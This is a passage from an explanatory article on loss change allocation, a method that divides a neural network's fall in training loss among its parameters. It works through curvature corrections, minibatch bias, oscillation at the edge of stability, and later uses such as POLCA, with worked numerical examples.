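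$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_t)\;\big(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\big)$$

This is the first-order estimate. Lan and colleagues say that a parameter helped at a given step if its share is negative, meaning that its movement lowered the loss, and that it hurt if its share is positive. A parameter's share is zero if it doesn't move or if it moves where the loss is flat.

A loss with two parameters shows how the division works and how badly the first-order estimate can fail:

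$$L=\tfrac12\,(a^2+9b^2)$$

The curvature is nine times as large along *b* as along *a*. If both parameters start at 1, the loss is 5 and the gradient is 1 for *a* and 9 for *b*. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient descent lowers *a* by 0.2, to 0.8, and *b* by 1.8, to −0.8, on the other side of the valley. The loss falls by 1.8, to 3.2.

The first-order estimate gives *a* a share of −0.2 and *b* a share of −16.2. Together they make a fall of 16.4, but the loss was only 5 to begin with. The estimate assumes that the slope for *b* stays at 9 throughout the step, when it actually shrinks to zero and then reverses. Halfway through the step, *a* is at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1, and both slopes are 0.9. Multiplying these slopes by the movements gives −0.18 for *a* and −1.62 for *b*, which add up to exactly −1.8. The midpoint gives the exact change here because each slope changes at a constant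 rate, so its midpoint value is also its average.

The table also shows what happens when the same step uses a learning rate of 0.25.

| | Rate 0.2, first order | Rate 0.2, midpoint | Rate 0.25, first order | Rate 0.25, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of *a* | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| Share of *b* | −16.20 | −1.62 | −20.25 | +2.53 |
| Sum | −16.40 | −1.80 | −20.50 | +2.31 |
| Real change in loss | −1.80 | −1.80 | +2.31 | +2.31 |

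The larger rate exceeds the stability limit for *b*, which is 2 divided by 9, or about 0.22. The step takes *b* past its minimum to −1.25, which increases *b*'s contribution to the loss, but the first-order estimate makes *b* look more helpful than it did at the smaller rate. Correcting for curvature can therefore change which parameters appear to help, as well as how much.

### Correcting for curvature

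In a real network the slopes don't change at a constant rate, and the midpoint alone is not enough. Lan and colleagues replace the starting gradient with a weighted average of three gradients, taken at the start, middle and end of the step:

$$\tfrac16\Big[\nabla L(\theta_t)+4\,\nabla L\big(\tfrac12\theta_t+\tfrac12\theta_{t+1}\big)+\nabla L(\theta_{t+1})\Big]$$

The weights 1, 4 and 1 come from Simpson's rule, a standard way of estimating an integral from a few points. Suppose the loss is *w*⁶ and the parameter *w* moves from 1 to 0, so the loss falls by exactly 1. The slope is 6 at the start, about 0.19 at the midpoint and 0 at the end.

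| Method | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| Starting slope only | 6 |
| Middle slope only | 0.19 |
| Simpson's rule | 1.125 |
| Simpson's rule on each half of the step | 1.008 |

The last row shows what to do if the error is still too large. Lan and colleagues repeatedly halved the interval until the shares at each step added up to within 0.001 of the real change in loss. They also kept the accumulated error at the end of training below 1 per cent.

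They tested the method on small image classifiers, including a simple fully connected network and ResNet-20, which has 20 layers. The first was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the second on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table compares the sum of the shares over a whole run with the real change in loss. A negative error means that the shares add up to a larger fall than the real one.

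| Training run | First-order error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% |
| Fully connected, Adam | −75% | 0.004% |
| ResNet-20, SGD | −1,190% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-20, Adam | −924% | 0.05% |

For ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first-order shares added up to a fall in loss nearly 13 times as large as the real one. The errors at different steps did not cancel out. The loss tends to curve upwards along the path of training, so the slope at the start of each step repeatedly overstates the fall.

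The shares should add up to the actual change in loss, which can be calculated separately, so a mismatch shows that the approximation has failed. This check can miss individual errors, though, because a share that is too high can cancel out another that is too low.

Some later work, such as *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), defines the shares by the simpler first-order estimate. The size of the resulting error depends on how far each step goes relative to the curvature. For the fully connected network, the error was far smaller with Adam than with plain SGD, but even with Adam it was 75 per cent. First-order shares therefore need checking against the real loss before anyone relies on their size or sign.

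### Whose gradient?

During training, minibatch gradients determine how far each parameter moves. LCA multiplies this movement by the gradient of the loss over the whole training set, because it divides up the change in that loss.

In the one-parameter model with two training examples, using the minibatch gradient can make the parameter appear to have helped when it raised the loss. At *w* = 2.6, the gradients for the two examples are −3.2 and +3.2, so the full gradient is zero. A minibatch containing only the first example moves *w* up by 0.16, and one containing only the second moves it down by 0.16. In both cases, multiplying the movement by the minibatch gradient gives −0.512, an apparent decrease, but the loss over the two examples rises by 0.064. With the full gradient and the correction for curvature, the parameter's share is +0.064.

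Under plain SGD, if researchers judge a parameter's movement by the same minibatch that caused it, the movement always appears, to first order, to reduce the loss. They therefore couldn't identify parameters that an unrepresentative minibatch had moved in the wrong direction.

If the training set is *N* times as large as a minibatch, calculating the full gradient takes about *N* times as long as an ordinary step. Correcting for curvature doubles this time, because each step needs a gradient at its midpoint as well as at its end. The gradient at the end also serves as the gradient at the start of the next step. For ResNet-20, which has only 273,066 parameters, these calculations took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or about 26 hours for 5,000 steps. Lan and colleagues spread the work over four processors. Storing the shares took 1.2 megabytes per step, or about 6 gigabytes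 for the run.

The full calculation is infeasible for a large language model. For the largest K2-Horizon model, whose main training phase went through its data about once, computing a single full gradient would take roughly as much computation as that whole phase. LCA would need two such gradients for each of the 450,000 steps. Lan and colleagues suggested estimating the gradient from a subset of the training data, but left open how well this would work.

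More detailed methods can require a lot of computation even for small models. *ExPLAIND* (2025) gives an exact decomposition for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and also divides the changes among training examples. Applying it to two small models took about 20 hours on a large graphics processor, while training them took less than 5 hours on part of a smaller one.

LCA can also divide changes in a loss other than the one that training lowers. Lan and colleagues used the training loss because they wanted to study learning separately from generalisation, but they point out that researchers could also calculate each parameter's share of the change in validation loss. A parameter that lowers the training loss while raising the validation loss is contributing to overfitting.

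### Movement and Fisher information

Other ways of scoring each parameter take less computation. The simplest is to measure how far the parameter moved, but this doesn't show whether the movement raised or lowered the loss. In the two-parameter example, raising the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.25 increased the movement of *b* by a quarter, from 1.8 to 2.25, while its contribution changed from a fall in loss of 1.62 to a rise of 2.53.

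Another common choice is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a parameter. For parameter *i* it is

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to answer *y* for input *x*. The average is over inputs and over answers drawn at random from the network's own predictions. The Fisher information is useful for finding parameters whose alteration would change the output a lot. But it describes the network at one moment, whether or not the parameter moves, and because it is an average of squares it can't be negative. It therefore can't show that a parameter hurt.

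Lan and colleagues call LCA "grounded" because its shares add up to the actual change in loss and have the same units as the loss. For example, if one layer's share is −0.01 and another's is +0.004, the two layers together lowered the loss by 0.006. The distances that parameters move and their Fisher information values don't add up to a change in loss in this way.

They also object that the Fisher information depends on the scale of the parameters. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and biases in one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves the output unchanged. The gradients for the first layer's weights are then half as large, so their Fisher information falls to a quarter. LCA shares don't change as long as the rescaled network passes through the same series of functions, because each weight in the first layer has half the gradient but moves twice as far, which leaves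 the product the same. But an optimiser would usually take different steps after rescaling, so a new training run could still have different shares.

The shares also depend on dividing the movement along individual parameters. POLCA, the method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), divides it along other directions.

### An earlier use: protecting old skills

The idea of dividing this integral among parameters is older than LCA. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, used it against catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task rapidly loses its ability to do an old one. They added up each parameter's contribution while the network learned the old task, then discouraged the most important parameters from moving while it learned the next. The new task's loss gets an extra term:

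$$c\sum_i\Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2,\qquad \Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi}$$

Here ω*ᵢ* is the fall in the old loss due to parameter *i*, Δ*ᵢ* is how far the parameter moved in total, and θ̃*ᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task. The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty, and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

In a simple case, the penalty reproduces the old loss exactly. Suppose training takes the two-parameter loss from (1, 1) to its minimum at (0, 0) in very small steps. The loss falls by 5, with *a* contributing 0.5 and *b* contributing 4.5. Each parameter has moved a distance of 1, so with *c* = 1 and ξ = 0 the penalty is 0.5*a*² + 4.5*b*², which is the old loss. Adding the penalty while training on a new task therefore has the same effect as adding the old loss, but doesn't require the old data. The match is exact because the curvature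 is constant and neither parameter affects the other's slope. For real networks, the penalty is only an approximation.

Zenke and colleagues tested their method by splitting the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each, which a network learned one after another. By the end, the network's accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to chance without the penalty, but had dropped only slightly with it.

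To save computation, they multiplied each movement by the minibatch gradient, which ordinary training already calculates. They warned that this would typically overestimate the contributions. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, worked out why. If the full gradient is *g* and the minibatch adds random noise σ, an SGD step with a learning rate of 1 moves the parameter by *g* + σ, ignoring the sign. The correct product is *g*(*g* + σ), but the minibatch version calculates (*g* + σ)². On average this adds the variance of the noise, which is never negative. In the example at *w* = 2.6, *g* is zero, so the whole apparent contribution comes from noise.

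In Benzing's experiments, this bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the estimate. He then tested one version of the method without the bias and another with only the bias. On a sequence of photograph classification tasks, the original method averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.5 per cent without the bias and 75.1 per cent with only the bias. Synaptic intelligence reduces forgetting, but these results make its success poor evidence that shares of the loss change identify a network's important parameters. Benzing attributes the success to a close relationship between the accumulated noise and the square root of the Fisher information.

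*Affect and Effect* (2026), which applies such methods to recognising emotions from recordings of brain activity, notes that the noise keeps accumulating, so a parameter's measured importance depends partly on when training stopped. Lan and colleagues avoid this bias by using the full gradient.

Benzing also proposed a remedy that takes less computation. It calculates the gradient from a second minibatch, independent of the one used for the update, and so adds only one minibatch gradient per step. At *w* = 2.6, the second minibatch is equally likely to contain either example, so the product is −0.512 half the time and +0.512 the other half, and averages zero. In his experiments, the sums from this method were almost identical to those from the full gradient, and he suggested using it to apply LCA to larger models. But a single product is still very noisy, so the method is better suited to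 totals over many steps and parameters than to deciding whether one parameter helped at one step. It also doesn't correct for curvature, and Benzing's sums still overstated the fall in the loss.

### Locating forgetting

In June 2019, a few months before Uber announced LCA, Wiewel and Yang used a similar integral in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* to study forgetting rather than prevent it. They trained a small image classifier on one task and then on another. As the classifier learned the second task, its loss on the first rose, and they divided this rise among the parameters. A positive share meant that the parameter's movement had contributed to forgetting.

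Wiewel and Yang compared three kinds of second task, with ten runs of each. In all three, the fully connected layers near the output contributed more to forgetting than the convolutional layers near the input. One of the convolutional layers lowered the loss on the old task on average. When the second task added new classes to the same output layer, the last layers contributed the most. Wiewel and Yang tested only one architecture, and they warned that such patterns depend heavily on the architecture and training settings.

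Like Lan and colleagues, they recommended checking whether the shares add up to the real change in loss, and adding points within each step if they don't. The earlier work on forgetting had already used such a division to investigate training, although Lan and colleagues thought nobody had. Their study did, however, cover ordinary training from start to finish and measure the size of the errors.

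### A share is not a causal effect

A parameter's share in LCA is the sum of its effects on the loss along the path that training took. Each effect is calculated from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when one parameter moves by a tiny amount while the others stay where they are. A share of −0.3 doesn't show that the loss would have been 0.3 higher if that parameter had stayed still, because the other parameters would then have had different gradients and moved differently.

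Suppose two parameters do the same job, with this loss:

$$L=\tfrac12\,(a+b-2)^2$$

Both start at 0, where the loss is 2. Since their gradients are always equal, they rise together, and training ends with both at 1 and a loss of zero. Each has contributed a fall of 1. Other ways of measuring how much *b* matters give different answers:

| Measure for *b* | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in the loss that LCA assigns to *b* | 1 |
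| Rise in the loss if *b* is set to 0 after training | 0.5 |
| Extra final loss if *b* stays frozen at 0 throughout training | 0 |

If *b* stays frozen, *a* simply continues to 2 and does the whole job, although it takes more steps to get there.

The division also depends on the route. If *a* had moved from 0 to 1 before *b* moved, *a* would have contributed 1.5 and *b* 0.5, although the starting point, end point and total fall would be the same. An optimiser jumps from one set of values to the next without passing through the points between them, so LCA has to assume a route. It uses a straight line for each jump, which is reasonable but not the only option.

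A share of zero can be just as misleading. If engineers freeze a layer at its random starting weights, its share is always zero because those weights never change. But the rest of the network may have learned to rely on them, and removing the layer could destroy the network's performance.

For the same reason, freezing a layer whose shares add up to a rise in the loss will not necessarily improve the network. The first layer of ResNet-20 was such a layer. When Lan and colleagues froze it from the start of training, the other layers reduced the loss by less, and the final loss was no better.

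Large shares may still help identify which parameters are worth testing. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined this using passages that Pythia models had memorised. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. At several checkpoints, they simulated an update on data that included these passages and calculated how much each parameter's movement lowered the loss on the memorised passages. They then took the finished model and zeroed the parameters that had contributed most.

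Many of the largest contributions came from the input embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Zeroing these parameters eventually stopped the model from recalling the memorised passages, but by then its predictions on other text had broken down too. Eichin and colleagues concluded that these contributions were a by-product of training rather than a sign of where the model stored the passages.

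The results were very different when the researchers left out the embeddings. In the billion-parameter model, zeroing about 0.002% of the parameters was enough to stop it from reciting the passages, if the contributions came from late in training. The smaller interventions changed the loss on the comparison text by less than 0.1. The simulated updates left out momentum, and the researchers don't know how the zeroing affected the model's other abilities. But the experiment shows that large shares can lead researchers to parameters that matter. The embeddings also had large shares, and the researchers needed the zeroing to see that they were different.

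## What did loss change allocation find in real training runs?

Lan and colleagues applied loss change allocation to whole training runs in 2019 and found that nearly half of the parameters raised the loss at a typical step. Some entire layers raised it over the whole run, and some layers made their biggest improvements on exactly the same steps.

Lan and colleagues studied four image classifiers. Two classified MNIST digits: a three-layer fully connected network with 84,060 parameters, and LeNet, an older convolutional network with 808,970. The other two, ResNet-20 and the 1.4-million-parameter AllCNN, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The MNIST runs took 880 steps, or four passes through the training data, and the CIFAR-10 runs took 5,000 steps. They trained each network with SGD, using momentum of 0.9, and again with Adam. They also trained the fully connected network without momentum.

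The experiments left out weight decay, learning-rate decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) to keep the results easy to interpret. Most serious training runs use at least some of these techniques, and all four networks are tiny by the standards of 2026. The findings describe how small classifiers train without these techniques, and a language model could behave differently.

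### Nearly half of the parameters hurt

The table gives the average percentage of parameters that helped at a step, leaving out those with a share of exactly zero.

| Network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no momentum | 53.7% | – |
| Fully connected | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| AllCNN | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 50.66% | 50.3% |

The percentage was only slightly higher early in training, when the loss was falling fastest. Parameters also differed little in how often they helped. In the ResNet run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the parameters that helped most often did so at 53 per cent of steps, and those that helped least often did so at 48 per cent.

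A figure near half sounds as if the network were barely learning, but with this many parameters a tiny majority is enough. Suppose every parameter of ResNet-20 changed the loss by the same amount at each step, and each independently had a 50.66 per cent chance of helping. Parameters that helped would outnumber those that hurt by about 3,600 on average, and chance would typically shift that lead by only about 520. The loss would fall at practically every step. (Real shares are far from equal. Lan and colleagues found many more extreme values, both helpful and harmful, than a normal distribution would produce.)

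If training used the full gradient, no momentum and extremely small steps, every parameter would move against its own gradient and none could hurt by raising the loss. Minibatch noise, momentum and long steps must therefore account for the parameters that do hurt. Noise explains only part of the effect. When Lan and colleagues enlarged ResNet's minibatches to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, the share of parameters helping rose only to 56.2 per cent, and the network did significantly worse on test images. With settings that trained the network well, the share stayed between 50.3 and 51.6 per cent.

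Zhou and colleagues think oscillation explains much of the pattern. A parameter's movement lowers the loss as it goes down one side of a valley, raises it as momentum carries the parameter past the lowest point and up the other side, and lowers it again once the parameter turns round. They show two parameters from ResNet's last layer whose values and gradients rise and fall together. Across the whole network, which was trained with SGD, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average, and their gradients changed sign every 9.5 steps.

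The first of those numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because momentum would produce almost the same one from pure noise. If the minibatch gradients were independent random numbers averaging zero, a momentum setting of 0.9 would give each update a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. For normally distributed noise, the chance that an update has the opposite sign to the previous one is then

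$$\frac{\arccos(0.9)}{\pi}\approx 0.144$$

which means a reversal about every 7.0 steps. The ResNet and AllCNN runs all averaged between 6.7 and 7.1. With momentum or Adam, weights in the MNIST networks reversed only every 10 to 17 steps, so their movements were more persistent than noise.

Sign changes in the gradient are better evidence of oscillation. The full gradient contains no sampling noise, so its sign changes only when the parameter crosses the lowest point of its valley or when other parameters move that point. But noisy updates can also push a parameter back and forth across the lowest point. To find out whether long steps do this on their own, researchers had to remove the noise.

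### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with the gradient over the full training set and tracked the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Optimisation theorists had usually assumed that in successful training the sharpness stays below the stability limit of 2 divided by the learning rate.

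In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the sharpness kept rising until it reached the limit. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, until the loss went up. Training should have collapsed at this point, but the sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above the limit, while the loss went up and down over short periods and fell over long ones. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started climbing again, towards the new limit of 300. They saw this behaviour, which they named the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small transformer.

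A learning rate small enough to avoid the edge of stability is usually impractical. When Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. The most common form of momentum, set to 0.9, raises the limit to 3.8 divided by the learning rate, but the sharpness then climbs to that value.

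Training survives because the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. A loss with two parameters shows how:

$$L=\tfrac12\,b\,a^2$$

The curvature along *a* is *b*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. The table shows gradient descent from *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, where the curvature is just above the limit.

| Step | Distance of *a* from zero | *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
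| 5 | 1.52 | 20.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.9 | 33.1 |
| 15 | 1.48 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

At every step *a* jumps to the other side of zero, and for ten steps it lands farther from it each time. But the gradient for *b* is half the square of *a*, so *b* falls faster as the swings widen. Once *b* drops below 20, the swings shrink.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, extend the argument to real networks. Suppose the parameters are a distance *x* from their average position *w̄* along the sharpest direction *u*. If *S* is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

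$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

As *x* alternates between positive and negative, the middle term averages out. The last term contains *x*², which is never negative, so it keeps pushing the parameters towards lower sharpness. Cohen and colleagues used this to calculate a smooth average path through training, which closely matched the long-term course of full-gradient runs on several architectures. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the swings add a fluctuating amount to the loss.

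In LCA's terms, *a* hurts at each of the first ten steps in the example, and *b* helps at all twenty. But *b* falls only because *a* is away from zero, so the movement that hurts also makes the system stable again.

Lan and colleagues used minibatches, and the rule does not carry over to them exactly. With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss tends to stay below the limit, by more when the minibatches are smaller. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, which they call batch sharpness, settles near 2 divided by the learning rate instead:

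$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[g_B^{\top}H_B\,g_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\lVert g_B\rVert^2\big]}$$

Here *g* and *H* are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on one minibatch, *B*, and the averages are over possible minibatches. Batch sharpness is the typical curvature of a minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) supports this with minibatches of three sizes, though the agreement is approximate. With a limit of 200 and minibatches of 100 examples, batch sharpness reached about 183.

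Andreyev and Beneventano also separate two kinds of oscillation. One occurs when noisy gradients make parameters wander around a low point, even where the loss is quite flat. The other occurs when the steps are too long for the curvature. To distinguish them, they raised the learning rate or shrank the minibatches partway through training. Oscillations caused by noise grew somewhat larger and then settled, whereas those caused by curvature made the loss shoot up. The loss shot up only if they made the change after the batch sharpness had reached its limit, but oscillation from noise was present through most of training. Both kinds probably contributed to the LCA figures, but LCA can't separate them because it gives a parameter that crosses the bottom of its valley the same share whichever kind of oscillation moved it.

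The near-even split also depends on counting individual parameters. Curvature in a trained network is concentrated in a few directions, each of which usually involves many parameters. When training swings back and forth along one of these directions, a large part of the network can alternate between helping and hurting. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which researchers split each update in two. The part along the high-curvature directions contained most of the gradient but often failed to lower the loss, while the small remainder did lower it. Deng and colleagues prove that, for losses with constant curvature, some learning rates make the first part raise the loss while the second lowers it. The earlier two-parameter example had this pattern at a learning rate of 0.25.

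*DOME* (2025) reports a related experiment on two small ResNets. Its method estimates the few directions along which gradients vary most from example to example, and removes them from every update. Training was no slower, and the loss at a given step was slightly lower. So a large part of each update may contribute little to learning in the long run, and the same may be true of much of the helping and hurting that LCA records.

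### Layers that hurt overall

Individual parameters are so noisy that Lan and colleagues also added up the shares by layer over whole runs. They expected every total to be negative, since the network as a whole was learning. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers consistently had positive totals across ten runs, while all the other layers helped reduce the loss. The result varied with the network and the optimiser.

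| Network and optimiser | Layers that hurt over the whole run |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | None |
| LeNet, SGD | None |
| ResNet-20, SGD | First and last |
| ResNet-20, Adam | First, and less consistently the last two |
| AllCNN, SGD | Last |
| AllCNN, Adam | None |

A ResNet trained on the same MNIST digits also had a last layer whose changes raised the loss overall, so the easier data doesn't explain why the first two networks had no such layer. Two other networks, modelled on the VGG family of image classifiers, had several such layers.

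Freezing ResNet's first layer from the start brought no gain, even though training that layer had raised the loss overall. The layer had lowered the loss for the first few hundred steps before starting to raise it, so Lan and colleagues also let it train until its total contribution to lowering the loss was greatest, and then froze it. This didn't improve the final loss either.

Freezing ResNet's last layer worked better. This layer has only about 650 of the network's 273,066 parameters, and it turns the final features into scores for the ten classes. When Lan and colleagues froze it at its random starting values, the earlier layers learned features that suited it, and both the training loss and the test loss ended lower than in normal runs. Reducing that layer's learning rate tenfold had a similar effect. In AllCNN, however, freezing the last layer made the loss worse, even though that layer's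 total was also positive, meaning its updates had raised the loss in normal runs. A positive total is a reason to try freezing a layer, but it doesn't predict whether freezing will lower the loss.

Zhou and colleagues did not think noise could explain why a layer's changes would raise the loss overall, because a minibatch gradient points the same way as the full gradient on average. Oscillation alone cannot explain it either, because in a valley that keeps its shape, a parameter lowers the loss on the way down by as much as it raised it on the way up.

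But the valley can change shape when other layers move. Suppose a parameter *w* has the loss ½*kw*², and other layers control *k*:

| Movement | Change in loss | Who gets the share |
|---|---|---|
| *w* climbs from 0 to 1 while *k* is 4 | +2.0 | *w* |
| Other layers lower *k* from 4 to 1 | −1.5 | Other layers |
| *w* returns from 1 to 0 while *k* is 1 | −0.5 | *w* |

The parameter and the loss are both back where they started, yet *w* has a total allocation of +1.5 and the other layers have −1.5. Lan and colleagues proposed that something like this happens to the last layer because it responds slightly later than the rest. By the time the last layer moves back downhill, the other layers have already flattened the slope. They call this delay a phase lag, like one pendulum swinging slightly behind another.

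Lan and colleagues tested the idea by changing the last layer's momentum. With momentum of 0.9, the gradients behind an update are nine steps old on average, and a delay of *n* steps needs momentum of *n*/(*n* + 1). They trained ResNet with the last layer's delay at each value from 9 down to 0, keeping every other layer at nine steps. As its delay fell, the last layer went from hurting to helping a great deal, and its total changed almost linearly with the delay. The layers next to it helped less and less, and eventually some of them hurt.

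This is good evidence that the timing of a layer's updates affects which layers get credit for the fall in loss. However, many training programs add up past gradients rather than averaging them, so removing momentum of 0.9 also cuts the total effect of each gradient to a tenth. If that applied here, the last layer was taking smaller steps as well as using more recent gradients. Smaller steps alone probably don't explain the result, because the tenfold cut in learning rate made the layer behave much as if it were frozen, whereas removing the delay made it help strongly.

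The test does not explain why the last layer would lag in an ordinary run, where every layer has the same momentum. Lan and colleagues also tested only ResNet this way, so other layers that increase the loss, such as the last layer of AllCNN, may do so for a different reason.

### Learning at the same moment

For the third finding, Lan and colleagues looked at when each layer learned. They calculated a separate loss for each class, such as all the images of the digit 7, and divided the changes in each loss among the layers. A layer has a peak for a class at a step if its movement lowered that class's loss more than on the steps just before and after. They took the 20 largest peaks for each layer and class in the fully connected network and counted the steps on which all three layers peaked together.

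On average, the peaks of all three layers coincided at 9.4 steps per class. For comparison, the researchers shifted each layer's peaks by a random amount of up to two steps in either direction, and the average fell to 0.4. All three layers receive the same shift one time in 25, which keeps their peaks aligned and would by itself leave an average of about 0.4. Almost no new alignments appeared by chance, so the original peaks did coincide to the exact step.

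The alignment was looser in ResNet, where at least half of the main layers peaked together on an average of 5.8 steps per class during the first 400 steps.

Large weight movements alone can't explain the pattern, because each step moves the weights once for all ten classes, while the peaks fall on different steps for different classes. Zhou and colleagues report that the gradients were synchronised too, with the loss for a class becoming steep for all the layers at the same time. They found this surprising, but layers don't learn independently, because training calculates all their gradients from the same errors at the output. If one update makes the network worse at recognising sevens, the gradient of that class's loss can grow in every layer at once, and the next suitable update lets them all improve together. The comparison with shifted peaks rules out only the weak rival explanation that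 layers learn independently. A stronger test would compare the count with what we would expect from this shared error signal.

Dividing the loss by class also showed which neurons specialised. One neuron in the first layer of the fully connected network did most of its learning on zeros, and another on zeros and eights. Lan and colleagues arranged the LCA shares of such a neuron's weights as an image, which gave some idea of what the neuron was learning. An image of the weights themselves had no clear pattern.

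### Loss change allocation in a translation model

The following year, *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* applied LCA to a transformer. Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and Tencent trained it on two standard collections of translated text, one German to English and one English to German. They used the gradient from a fresh random minibatch at each step instead of the full gradient, then averaged the shares over 15 steps. Training took only twice as long as usual.

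To check this shortcut, they compared it with the full calculation on a sample of 10,000 sentences. Both versions ranked 15 parts of the network by their contribution, and the two rankings differed in the order of only 5 out of 105 pairs, a rank correlation of 0.905. This is encouraging for an approximation that Lan and colleagues had left as an open question. But the full calculation also used the first-order formula, so the comparison doesn't reveal errors from curvature, which were very large in the original image classifiers.

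Layers in the middle of the calculation contributed most, rather than the tables at either end that convert between words and numbers. Higher layers of the decoder, which produces the translation, contributed more than lower ones. According to the paper's results section, the first and last layers of the encoder, which processes the source text, contributed more than those between them. But according to its introduction, the largest contributor was the last encoder layer alone, and according to its conclusion, it was the first alone.

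Vectors for common words lowered the loss far more than those for rare words. The researchers offer this as an explanation for why models translate rare words badly. That is plausible, but training also updates common words more often, and getting them right reduces the average loss more. The low scores for the word tables also need careful interpretation, because the researchers divided each part's total by its number of parameters, so a very large table could score low while contributing a lot in total.

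The study extends the method to transformers but does not test any of the three original findings on them. It leaves open whether half of a transformer's parameters increase the loss, whether its layers lag, and whether they peak together.

### Which proposed uses did anyone try?

Lan and colleagues hoped that LCA would improve training as well as understanding. They tested two of their ideas, freezing layers whose changes raised the loss and giving one layer its own learning rate or momentum. Freezing the last layer of ResNet improved the result, and freezing its first layer would save some computation without harming the network. These experiments were on particular layers, so an engineer would have to repeat them for each new design.

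The loss change allocation paper suggests pruning, which removes parameters that a network can do without, but includes no pruning experiment. Removing parameters only because their total share of the loss change is small would be risky, since a network can depend on parameters that never moved. Eichin and colleagues later removed parameters according to similar shares, but to erase memorised text rather than to make the model smaller.

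Lan and colleagues also hoped to find and restrain the parameters responsible for overfitting. The translation study came closest to this by calculating contributions on both training and test data. The parts of the network contributed in similar proportions on both, so none was an obvious target, and the researchers did not try restraining any of them. Lan and colleagues also suggested using LCA to spot badly chosen settings or to design an optimiser that allows for oscillation, but they did not try either in the original paper.

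POLCA, the later version of LCA in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, allocates changes in loss to directions of high curvature instead of individual parameters. Gradient descent tends to oscillate along these directions, so the method also has to correct for curvature.

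## Can loss attribution show which skills a language model learns, and when?

In loss change allocation (LCA), whether something helped or hurt can depend on the choice to divide the loss among individual parameters. Suppose two parameters have the loss

$$L=\tfrac12\,(x+y)^2$$

and a training step moves them from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Their sum is 2 throughout, so the loss never changes. But the slope for each parameter also stays at 2, so LCA gives *x*, which fell by 1, a share of −2, and gives *y*, which rose by 1, a share of +2.

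A researcher could describe the same movement along two other axes, one where *x* and *y* rise together and one where *x* rises while *y* falls.

| Direction | Movement | Slope | Share of the loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| *y* | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| *x* and *y* together | 0 | 2.83 | 0 |
| *x* against *y* | −1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Movement along either axis of the second pair neither helped nor hurt. Both pairs of shares add up to the true change of zero, so checking the total can't show which pair of axes is better.

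A language model's skills probably involve many parameters, so attributing the loss to single parameters is unpromising. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, which grew out of the workshop paper *Loss in the Crowd*, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra instead divide the loss among chosen directions in parameter space. Their method, POLCA, also treats each predicted token separately. If the loss on several tokens falls along the same direction at the same time, the tokens may depend on the same skill. Unlike the studies of copying and grammar, POLCA doesn't require researchers to choose a skill in advance.

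### How POLCA works

Kangaslahti and colleagues first choose the directions, one at each checkpoint. Each is the direction in which the training loss has the highest curvature, among those perpendicular to the directions already chosen. In their arithmetic experiment, they added one direction every 200 steps, which gave them 50 directions for a model with 9.5 million parameters.

They chose directions of high curvature because they expect the gradients of different examples to vary most along them, so these directions may separate one kind of example from another. Rosenfeld and Andrej Risteski had earlier found that training oscillates along different directions for different examples, mainly because of features that people can recognise.

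The second step is to calculate each token's share along each direction between one checkpoint and the next:

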